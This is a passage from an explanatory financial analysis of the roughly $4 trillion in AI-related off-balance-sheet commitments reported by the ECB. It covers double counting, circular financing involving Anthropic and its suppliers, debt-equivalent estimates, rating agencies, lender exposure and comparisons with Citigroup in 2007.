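| The cloud company orders chips | $40 billion | $180 billion |
| The chip designer reserves manufacturing capacity | $15 billion | $195 billion |

The contracts total $195 billion, although the developer, who is the final customer, has promised only $100 billion. Each company owes what it signed for, but if everything goes as planned, the developer's $100 billion pays for all the other contracts.

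An accountant who treated the three companies as a single group would get an even lower figure. The accountant would exclude the computing contract and the chip order because they are payments within the group. That leaves $40 billion for the landlords and $15 billion for the manufacturer, so the group owes outsiders $55 billion.

The ECB's sample contains a complete chain of this kind. Anthropic buys computing from Google, Google runs much of it on TPUs that Broadcom helps design and supply, and Broadcom orders the chips from a foundry. The sample also includes several other pairs of buyers and sellers.

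| Buyer | Seller | Amount promised | Related commitments that may also be in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276.2 billion | Their leases, chip orders and power contracts |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Broadcom's orders from manufacturers |
| Alphabet | Broadcom | Not published separately | Broadcom's orders from manufacturers |
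| Hyperscalers | Nvidia | Not published separately | Nvidia's orders for memory and other parts |

Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion in its 2 November filing, according to Sean. They were about $269 billion in the October version of its prospectus, which is slightly closer to the ECB's date. With the Broadcom leases added, Anthropic had promised roughly $430 billion to four other companies in the sample, or about a tenth of the $4 trillion. The hyperscalers' chip orders would increase the overlap, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

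Guarantees can also add to the total. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article from the investment platform Augment, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June. A special-purpose vehicle would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the safer part of the debt. A count of commitments would then include both Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's guarantee, although they exist to repay the same lenders.

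There is no sign that the ECB removed any of these overlaps. Lichtenberg describes no such adjustment, and the word "total" suggests a plain sum. Removing the overlaps using company filings would also have been hard. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found 18 relationships. In only four of them did both sides name each other. Alphabet and Microsoft did not name Anthropic, and Alphabet referred to "a private company". An analyst can use the prospectus to remove Anthropic's payments to Microsoft, but can't tell from Microsoft's filings which of its leases and chip orders serve Anthropic.

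### Circular financing

Some of the money in these chains comes from the sellers. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends it on computing from a cloud company, which spends $8 billion of it on the designer's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and the designer reports $8 billion, but nobody outside the three companies has paid anything.

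This is circular financing, and the ECB objects that such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". Investors may take the orders as evidence of demand for AI, even though the seller's financing is part of the reason for them. Vujčić writes in the ECB's foreword that the practice makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

A November 2025 deal connected three of the eight companies in this way. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owns stakes in OpenAI and CoreWeave, both of which depend on its chips.

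Readers can use Anthropic's prospectus to estimate how much of the company's promised spending the suppliers might finance. The table uses Zinner's account of the Google and Amazon agreements and Rijo's account of the Broadcom notes, all from the spring of 2026.

| Supplier | Shares bought | Further financing promised | Anthropic's promised spending | Financing as a share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
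| Google | $10.0 billion | Up to $20 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion | Up to $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion | 18% |
| Broadcom | None | Up to $42 billion | About $161.2 billion | 26% |

The three suppliers could therefore provide $92 billion, a little under a quarter of what Anthropic has promised them. Their older investments would raise the share somewhat, but most of the money still has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had $17.0 billion of revenue and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, so its customers already pay for a lot of computing.

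The conditions tie the financing closely to the purchases. Amazon's money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, and Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Broadcom's notes are the most circular of the three arrangements because the agreement rules out paying any of the amount in cash. When Anthropic draws on a note, Broadcom gets a promise of later payment instead of rent.

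These financing promises are themselves off-balance-sheet commitments. If the ECB counted promises to invest or lend, its total may include up to $77 billion that Google, Amazon and Broadcom have offered Anthropic, as well as the computing and rent Anthropic would pay for with that money.

The suppliers' stakes have also become very valuable on paper. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon values its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. The holding includes $146.2 billion of convertible notes, a form of loan that can turn into shares. In its accounts, Anthropic values the same notes, on the same day, at $130.5 billion. Borrowers and lenders measure loans differently, so some difference is normal, but a gap of $15.7 billion shows how uncertain such valuations are.

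Readers of the accounts can easily miss ties this large. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Cape Fear Advisors points out that the prospectus defines principal shareholders and related persons by their voting shares, so its sections on these groups leave out the largest suppliers.

### Different kinds of promise in one sum

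Even without any overlaps, the total would still add together different kinds of amounts. It probably combines payments due next month with payments due in the 2040s, and includes guarantees at their maximum possible cost. The Fed warns that its own similar figures are not directly comparable with debt.

Anthropic's payment schedule illustrates how much timing matters for a company with long contracts. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the company's $900.9 billion total is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If payments are spread evenly within each period and the remainder is spread evenly to 2045, the total has a present value of about $630 billion at a 6% interest rate, or 70% of the published figure. If the remainder is all due by the end of 2036, the present value is about $690 billion, or 77%. Discounting makes much less difference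 for purchase commitments due within a few years, such as Nvidia's orders for parts.

The contracts also pay for services the companies will use. In the earlier example, a supplier borrowed $70 against a $100 contract for computing. The buyer's payments repay that loan with interest, but they also cover the supplier's electricity, staff and profit. If the buyer had borrowed the money and built the data centre itself, it would still have to pay for electricity and staff every year, and those future bills wouldn't count as debt. Counting all $100 as debt therefore makes a company that rents look more indebted than one that owns its data centre.

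A buyer that does not need the computing it has committed to buy normally loses only part of the amount. If it has promised $100 billion and can resell the capacity for $70 billion, it loses $30 billion. At present, long contracts may even be worth more than they cost, since Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing in the third quarter than it would have under multi-year contracts. That could change quickly if new data centres open faster than demand grows.

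Nvidia's orders for memory are even less like debt, because the company can usually pay for them by selling the finished products. Retailers and carmakers also make large commitments to suppliers, and analysts don't add these to the companies' debt.

### Commitments unrelated to AI

Some of the $4 trillion would exist without AI. Amazon leases warehouses and buys film and sports rights, Alphabet's purchase commitments include video rights, and all of the companies rent offices. Their filings rarely separate these contracts from AI spending.

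Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion of AI-related commitments at the five hyperscalers. Nvidia had at least $160 billion of memory orders in August, and Anthropic probably had between $300 billion and $600 billion of commitments at the end of June. Together these come to roughly $3.3 trillion to $3.6 trillion, nearly all of it for AI. If the ECB's total is close to $4 trillion, that leaves roughly $440 billion to $740 billion for Broadcom, the rest of Nvidia's orders and everything unrelated to AI.

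On these figures, the unrelated share is at most 11% to 18%, and probably well below that. This assumes that Moody's and the ECB count similar contracts. The upper limit also depends on the ECB's unrounded total, and would be above 25% if that total were $4.5 trillion.

Many contracts also can't be clearly divided into AI and other uses. Google can use the same data centre to train an AI model, rank search results and store photographs, and it may not know how much capacity each will take when it signs the lease. An analyst who counts the whole building as AI will get a much higher figure than one who counts only the chips designed for AI.

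The distinction between AI and other commitments matters for headlines about "AI commitments" and for estimating what would happen if demand for AI fell. It doesn't affect whether the commitments resemble debt, because Amazon has to pay rent on a warehouse just as it does on a data centre.

### The case for treating the commitments as debt

The ECB has good reasons to call promises to pay for other companies' data centres and chips "debt-like in economic terms". The payments have fixed dates, they often don't fall if the buyer uses less than it expected, and lenders have made loans because of them. A hyperscaler that stopped paying would face lawsuits and probably have to pay higher interest on new bonds. A 15-year take-or-pay contract and a 15-year bond place similar demands on the company's future cash.

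The buyer's income may be much less certain. Kahn notes that Anthropic is bound to its computing contracts while its customers can leave at any time. The payments due in the next 12 months are slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it needs to keep growing to cover its commitments comfortably. According to a Swedish report, *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), the ECB also found that the companies' debts run longer than the useful life of much of what they finance, especially advanced chips. A long commitment can create the same problem if the buyer is still paying for equipment it no longer wants to use.

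An earlier change to lease accounting supports the ECB's view that payments can be debt-like before accountants recognise them. In 2005 the SEC's staff estimated that companies listed in the United States had about $1.25 trillion of undiscounted operating lease payments off their balance sheets. Credit analysts already added an estimate of such leases to companies' debt, and since 2019 US standards have required listed companies to record most of them as liabilities. But the requirement covers only leases that have started, and companies record them at present value rather than as an undiscounted total.

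A tally from filings can also be too low, because it leaves out renewal periods that a company will probably use and Anthropic's estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of later TPU purchases. The largest omission is OpenAI, which has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which describes a tracker of computing contracts, puts OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including "up to" amounts, and most of OpenAI's have no published cancellation terms.

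The ECB's total includes what Oracle and Microsoft have promised to landlords and chip suppliers to serve OpenAI, but not what OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle and Microsoft. Adding OpenAI's commitments would raise the gross total to about $4.7 trillion. Much of the increase would be double counting, because OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover the two companies' own commitments. But leaving them out hides how much Oracle and Microsoft depend on OpenAI, whose accounts outsiders can't check.

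### Recorded debt and recorded liabilities

The ECB said the commitments were "well in excess" of the companies' recorded liabilities. The seven companies other than Anthropic had around $800 billion of debt, although EconoTimes and Barr differ on when the debt passed that level. The ECB's $4 trillion is about five times that amount.

Total liabilities are larger, since they include much more than borrowing. The companies' accounts for mid-2025 provide a starting point.

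| Company | Balance sheet date | Total liabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 30 June 2025 | $348 billion |
| Microsoft | 30 June 2025 | $276 billion |
| Oracle | 31 May 2025 | $147 billion |
| Alphabet | 30 June 2025 | $139 billion |
| Meta | 30 June 2025 | $100 billion |
| Broadcom | 3 August 2025 | $92 billion |
| Nvidia | 27 July 2025 | $41 billion |
| Total | | $1,143 billion |

The seven companies' bonds and loans made up a little over $300 billion of that. If this debt reached $700 billion to $800 billion a year later, it grew by $400 billion to $500 billion. Other liabilities must have grown too, as new data centres opened and construction bills came in. If that growth was $100 billion to $400 billion, the seven companies' total liabilities were about $1.6 trillion to $2.0 trillion in mid-2026.

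Anthropic adds at least the convertible notes that Amazon holds and recorded at $130.5 billion in September. With these, the eight companies' liabilities come to very roughly $1.8 trillion to $2.2 trillion. The ECB's total is about twice that, so its statement is true on both measures. Even if the seven companies' liabilities had doubled in a year, the commitments would still be well over $1 trillion higher.

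Recorded liabilities are also an imperfect measure of what the companies have to pay. Zinner puts the loans behind Anthropic's convertible notes at only $6.2 billion, so nearly all of the $130.5 billion seems to come from the rise in Anthropic's value, which makes the right to convert the notes into shares more valuable. Amazon records advance payments from its customers as liabilities, but it will settle most of them by providing a service rather than by paying cash. A lender working out what the eight companies have to pay would need to adjust the recorded liabilities as well as the commitments.

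### An illustrative debt equivalent

A rough calculation can illustrate how much of the $4 trillion might be comparable with debt. It is not an ECB or Fed estimate, and several of its assumptions are guesses. It divides exactly $4 trillion into $1.4 trillion of leases that have not yet started, $2.4 trillion of purchase commitments and $0.2 trillion of guarantees. The lease figure combines Anthropic's leases with the hyperscalers', and the guarantee figure comes from the maximums that Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta have published. The rest is counted as purchase commitments, although it could include promises to invest.

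| Part of the total | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leases not yet commenced, $1.4 trillion | Remove $160 billion owed to Broadcom and value the rest at 55%: $0.68 trillion | Keep all of them and value them at 65%: $0.91 trillion |
| Purchase commitments, $2.4 trillion | Remove $600 billion between the eight companies, treat 25% of the rest as debt-like and value that at 75%: $0.34 trillion | Keep all of them, treat 75% as debt-like and value that at 85%: $1.53 trillion |
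| Guarantees, $0.2 trillion | Expected cost of 5%: $0.01 trillion | Expected cost of 25%: $0.05 trillion |
| Debt equivalent | About $1.0 trillion | About $2.5 trillion |

The valuations discount payments that fall due later. They count leases at 55% and 65% of total payments. For comparison, a 15-year lease that starts in two years is worth 58% of its total payments today, at 6% interest. The percentages for purchases are higher because many orders for chips and parts fall due sooner than rent.

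The $600 billion of purchases between the eight companies consists of Anthropic's $269 billion of cloud minimums and a guess of about $330 billion for the hyperscalers' orders from Nvidia and Broadcom. The high case includes these contracts because each company has to pay what it owes, even if another company in the sample receives the money. Neither case deducts contracts unrelated to AI or leases that a tenant might be able to cancel before handover.

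The debt-like share of purchases is the most important assumption and the hardest to check. It is the part of the payments that repays the cost of long-lived assets, rather than covering electricity, staff, profit, or parts the buyer will soon resell. Raising it from 25% to 75% in the low case, with everything else unchanged, adds almost $0.7 trillion. The Fed found more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. This somewhat supports a high share because take-or-pay contracts are the firmest kind of purchase, although a firm contract can still be mostly for electricity.

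Even the low case of $1.0 trillion is higher than the $800 billion of debt on the seven companies' balance sheets, so including these commitments would more than double their apparent debt. The comparison with total liabilities is much less clear, because the range of $1.0 trillion to $2.5 trillion runs from about half of the eight companies' recorded liabilities to slightly more than all of them. The undiscounted commitments are twice those liabilities.

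## What happens to the commitments if AI revenue disappoints

If AI earns what investors expect, the eight companies should be able to pay what they have promised. If it earns less, the ECB says in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, the full debt behind the AI build-out "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets". The companies' leverage (debt relative to what a company owns or earns) and credit ratings would also worsen, according to the ECB.

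Earnings wouldn't have to fall for this to begin, because investors already expect them to grow quickly. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) cited analysts' forecasts that earnings per share in the technology sector of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will grow by about 45% a year for three to five years. At that rate, they would triple in three years, so they could double over that period and still fall well short of the forecast.

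Lagarde's possible triggers include a cheaper open-source AI model that forces prices down, and shortages of energy, chips or grid connections. A price war would cut revenue without changing the contracts. A shortage would cut revenue too, but it would also delay some of the deliveries the companies have to pay for, which would reduce the financial harm.

### From weak earnings to higher leverage

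A company that earns less than it planned would normally cut investment first, and the hyperscalers have plenty to cut. But where they have signed firm contracts for next year's chips and buildings, they can only stop signing new ones. They still have to pay for the existing contracts out of a smaller cash flow, and may have to borrow to do so.

Some obligations would reach the balance sheet over the same period even if AI did well.

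| Obligation | What happens as data centres open | What happens only under stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease not yet commenced | The tenant records a liability at handover | The tenant writes down its right to use the building, but still owes the rent |
| Purchase commitment | The buyer pays for each delivery out of its cash flow | The buyer borrows to pay, or takes a loss on parts it can't sell |
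| Guarantee | The guarantor normally pays nothing | Payment becomes probable, so the guarantor records a larger liability |
| Vehicle's own debt | It stays in the vehicle's accounts | The company may take control of the vehicle and consolidate its debt |

The hyperscalers' leases will add liabilities to their balance sheets even if AI revenue disappoints, as long as developers deliver the buildings. If all $1.3 trillion of the leases ran for 15 years, they would add about $850 billion as the buildings opened, most of it over the next decade. That is slightly more than the debt that the ECB's seven listed companies had on their books in mid-2026.

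Guarantees, which cost money only if something goes wrong, make up about 5% of Moody's $2.8 trillion count. That total includes more than $1 trillion of leases, $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments and $137 billion of guarantees, according to 杨, in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. Guarantees had grown from $51 billion the year before, and purchase commitments had roughly tripled from $528 billion. Moody's cautions that the companies won't end up paying the full amount in cash.

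The ECB's term "full debt" seems too strong if it refers to all the commitments, because many purchase commitments never become liabilities in full and the companies can cancel some of their contracts. If a vehicle defaults on debt that no hyperscaler has guaranteed, its lenders bear the loss. The claim is more plausible if the ECB means only the leases and the borrowing behind them.

A simplified example shows why the same leases can be harmless or dangerous. A company has $100 billion of debt, $20 billion of lease liabilities and $100 billion of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and in this example also before rent). Lenders use EBITDA as a rough measure of the cash available to pay them. Over three years the company moves into data centres that add $100 billion of lease liabilities.

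| | Debt | Lease liabilities | Yearly EBITDA | Debt and leases divided by EBITDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | $100 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | 1.2 |
| Three years later, revenue as planned | $100 billion | $120 billion | $180 billion | 1.2 |
| Three years later, revenue disappoints | $160 billion | $120 billion | $110 billion | 2.5 |

If revenue goes to plan, higher earnings offset the new leases and the ratio stays at 1.2. If revenue falls short, the missing earnings raise the ratio to 2.0, and the $60 billion the company borrows to fill part of the gap raises it further to 2.5.

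### How rating agencies count the commitments

Rating agencies count obligations before they reach the balance sheet. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) describes how S&P Global Ratings projects each large hyperscaler's debt-like commitments over the next few years as a multiple of EBITDA, then compares that multiple with the level at which it would downgrade the company. The limits differ by company. A firm with the top triple-A rating can carry much less debt relative to EBITDA before losing that rating than a lower-rated firm can before falling to junk.

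S&P's forecasts cover several years, so they should already include leases that start on schedule. This weakens one step in the ECB's argument, because S&P would learn little new when such a lease moves onto the balance sheet. Ratings would suffer mainly because EBITDA had fallen short of the forecast.

According to Nangle, the six largest American hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on AI investment, so S&P's forecasts assume that the spending will pay off. S&P counts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX as the six, and expects them to spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and AI from 2025 to 2030. If its generous assumption about returns turned out to be wrong, S&P might have to reconsider several ratings at once.

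S&P also suspects that hyperscalers have obligations it doesn't know about. Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, reports this view from October, along with S&P's judgement that no ratings needed to change yet. In Wallstreetcn's fuller account, S&P's Mark Habib explained that hyperscalers may effectively back data-centre projects or smaller AI companies without disclosing it. S&P may never learn of this backing if it doesn't rate the deal. S&P has not estimated the amount, according to the headline of EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). The ECB's estimate would also miss undisclosed backing, because it is based on company filings.

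Parts of the ECB's downside case are already happening to Oracle. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, because of its heavy AI spending and uncertain path to profit. One more cut would make its bonds junk, which many insurers and bond funds can hold only in small amounts. Oracle also has to put nearly all of its leases on the balance sheet within three years, and much of its expected revenue depends on OpenAI. It could be in serious financial difficulty while Microsoft and Alphabet could still easily pay what they owe.

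Habib said S&P could change its view of the other hyperscalers if it decided their spending was unsustainable. This might happen if they invested even more, or if fierce competition slowed their revenue growth.

Bond investors have been quicker to react. The ECB notes that spreads on hyperscaler bonds, the extra interest investors want for the risk, have widened relative to those on other corporate bonds. Lagarde attributes the higher borrowing costs to the volume of bonds, so they don't necessarily mean that investors expect defaults. The bonds of CoreWeave and other small cloud companies have also fallen in price, and Wallstreetcn reports that investors are worried about these companies' aggressive borrowing.

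### Developers and smaller cloud companies

A developer that leases to a hyperscaler has a fairly safe income, because Microsoft or Meta would probably keep paying rent on a half-empty building. The developer could still get into financial trouble if its loan falls due before the lease ends.

A developer can face a shortfall when it refinances, even if its tenant has never missed a payment. The Hut 8 lease, for example, has rent of $400 million a year for 18 years, set here against an illustrative loan of $3.1 billion at 7%. If the developer repays the loan on an 18-year schedule but the lender wants the remaining balance back after five years, the developer will then owe about $2.6 billion. If AI revenue has disappointed by that time, a new lender might charge 10% and want the rent to be 1.5 times the yearly loan payment, instead of 1.3 times. The remaining 13 years of rent would then support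 a loan of only about $1.9 billion, and the developer would have to find the other $0.7 billion elsewhere.

Loans of this length are common in at least part of the market. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies had an average maturity of 4.7 years. Their sample includes software and data companies, so loans for data centres may well run longer.

The danger is more immediate when the tenant is an AI company that depends on growth. If the tenant stops paying, the developer turns first to any guarantor, such as Nvidia at OpenAI's campus in Ohio. Without a guarantor, it has to find another tenant, probably while other developers are doing the same. Losses fall first on the vehicle's owners and then on its lenders. Smaller cloud companies are in a worse position than landlords because they spent much of their borrowed money on chips, which can lose most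 of their value within a few years.

### Who lent the money

The Fed found that the largest US bank holding companies have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to this kind of finance, Lichtenberg reports. The figure covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. It is much broader than data-centre lending because it could include a bank's business with Microsoft or an electricity company.

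The $1 trillion is not an estimate of losses. A 5% loss on the full amount would be $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024. But losses would be uneven, and a bank that had lent mostly to weak developers could be badly hurt. According to EconoTimes, the Fed considers the banking system sound and resilient, and it examines these exposures in its annual stress test, which estimates how large banks would cope with a severe recession.

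Adding the $1 trillion to the ECB's $4 trillion would count some money twice, because some of the promised payments will repay bank loans. Some bank money also reaches developers through private credit funds that borrow from banks.

Outside the banks, the Fed estimates that public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion, but it says private deals make the full amount hard to measure. Aldasoro and colleagues put private credit lending to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion, or almost 8% of all private credit loans. They project that this lending will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The average fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI, though a few funds may have had far more.

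Some of these lenders were already under strain in the autumn. According to the Fed's review, business development companies, American funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, had fallen in price. Investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and funds continued to limit withdrawals. Leverage was historically high at large life insurers and at its highest since at least 2013 among hedge funds. A fund that limits withdrawals avoids selling its loans cheaply, but its investors may then sell something else to raise cash.

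Lagarde describes the euro area's exposure to AI-related debt as low "for now". She thinks most of the damage would come from falling share prices and contagion between markets. According to Xinhua, the ECB's Review warns of "extreme market concentration" in American technology shares. A European pension fund that owns no data-centre debt could therefore still lose heavily through an ordinary share index fund.

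The ECB has also simulated a severe global shock to private credit markets. According to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, direct losses at euro area institutions were limited, but insurers and pension funds could lose more as the shock spread to shares, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt). The simulation covers private credit in general, so its results are only a rough guide to a shock that starts with AI.

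### The comparison with Citigroup in 2007

Lichtenberg describes the ECB's downside case as a slow-motion version of what happened to the American bank Citigroup in 2007. That December, Citigroup announced that it would take $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet. These vehicles bought long-term securities, largely with loans they had to replace every few months. When investors stopped lending to them, Citigroup stepped in to prevent downgrades and forced sales at low prices.

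In both cases, a company's accounts don't clearly show what it may have to pay, and outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the losses. Barr said such opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Investors who don't know which funds hold bad loans may withdraw from all of them.

Citigroup's contracts also largely did not require it to rescue the vehicles, but it decided that letting them fail would cost more. A hyperscaler could reach the same conclusion about a data-centre vehicle. Meta could walk away from Hyperion and pay only what its guarantee requires, but lenders would remember this the next time it wanted a similar deal. Habib's concern about undisclosed backing is similar, and a count based on contracts can't measure support that no contract requires.

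The main difference is how soon lenders can get their money back. Citigroup's vehicles had to replace their borrowing within months. Holders of a data-centre vehicle's 20-year bonds can't demand early repayment as long as the vehicle keeps to the terms, even if the bonds fall sharply in price. The developer in the Hut 8 example has five years before it has to refinance.

The companies behind the commitments also differ. Citigroup was a bank with its own short-term funding, so doubts about its vehicles could quickly make it harder for the whole bank to borrow. Amazon has no depositors to lose, and it could cut investment to bring its spending closer to its large operating cash flow. Anthropic, Oracle or a small cloud company would be much less protected than Amazon.

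The comparison is less reassuring on size, because Citigroup's $49 billion was only about 2% of its $2.2 trillion in total assets, whereas even the low estimate of the debt equivalent, $1.0 trillion, is about half of the eight companies' recorded liabilities. If AI revenue disappoints, the effects would therefore probably unfold more slowly than the 2007 crisis but eventually bring more debt onto the companies' balance sheets.

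### The case for calm

In *AI and Financial Stability*, a paper for the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, Torsten Slok (2026) argues that long-term funding makes this boom more stable than earlier ones. He says shares and short-term bank credit paid for much of the late-1990s technology boom. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds now supply much more of the money, and they can wait decades to be repaid. He cites research that found insurers to be "safe hands" that help steady prices in a downturn.

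Slok works at Apollo Global Management, which invests in this kind of debt and was arranging a $36 billion deal for chips leased to Anthropic in the same month. His argument could still be right, but Apollo's financial interest is a reason to check it carefully.

His point about funding is good, and it is the main reason the 2007 comparison is imperfect. But it works better for buildings than for chips, because a pension fund that can wait 20 years still loses money if the chips it financed are obsolete after six. The ECB's simulation also suggests that insurers and pension funds could bear much of the loss in a wider sell-off. They might avoid making the fall worse by holding on to their bonds, but they would still take losses.

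Slok also argues that many private data-centre loans are at least as safe as the bonds of the hyperscalers and chip companies that guarantee them, because the lenders have an additional claim on land and equipment. That would be true if the companies guaranteed the debt in full, but Meta's guarantee at Hyperion is narrower. Investors wanted more interest there than on Meta's own bonds, so they evidently saw the Hyperion debt as riskier. The land and equipment would also be worth least when demand for computing was weak, which is when lenders would most need to sell them.

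His most optimistic claim is that demand for AI computing is unlikely to hit the kind of ceiling that ended earlier technology booms. He may be right about the long run, but lenders need the revenue before their loans fall due. The telecoms companies of the 1990s correctly predicted that people would one day use enormous amounts of data, and many of them went bankrupt before it happened.

Slok accepts that AI could fall short, and expects shares and AI-related bonds to drop fairly quickly if it does. He thinks long-term funding could still make the decline slower and more orderly than in past technology busts.

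Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS, a more independent source, judged the risks moderate in January. They point out that Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were more than five times as large as the AI boom, relative to the economy. But when past booms ended, economic growth fell by more than one percentage point on average. The largest fall followed the dot-com boom, which was among the smaller ones.

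Aldasoro and colleagues also found that private credit funds charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged everyone else. Lenders therefore seemed to consider AI an average risk, while share prices implied exceptional profits. They conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. If shareholders are expecting too much, share prices could fall a long way while most borrowers keep paying. Lenders who have underestimated the risk are earning too little interest to cover future defaults.
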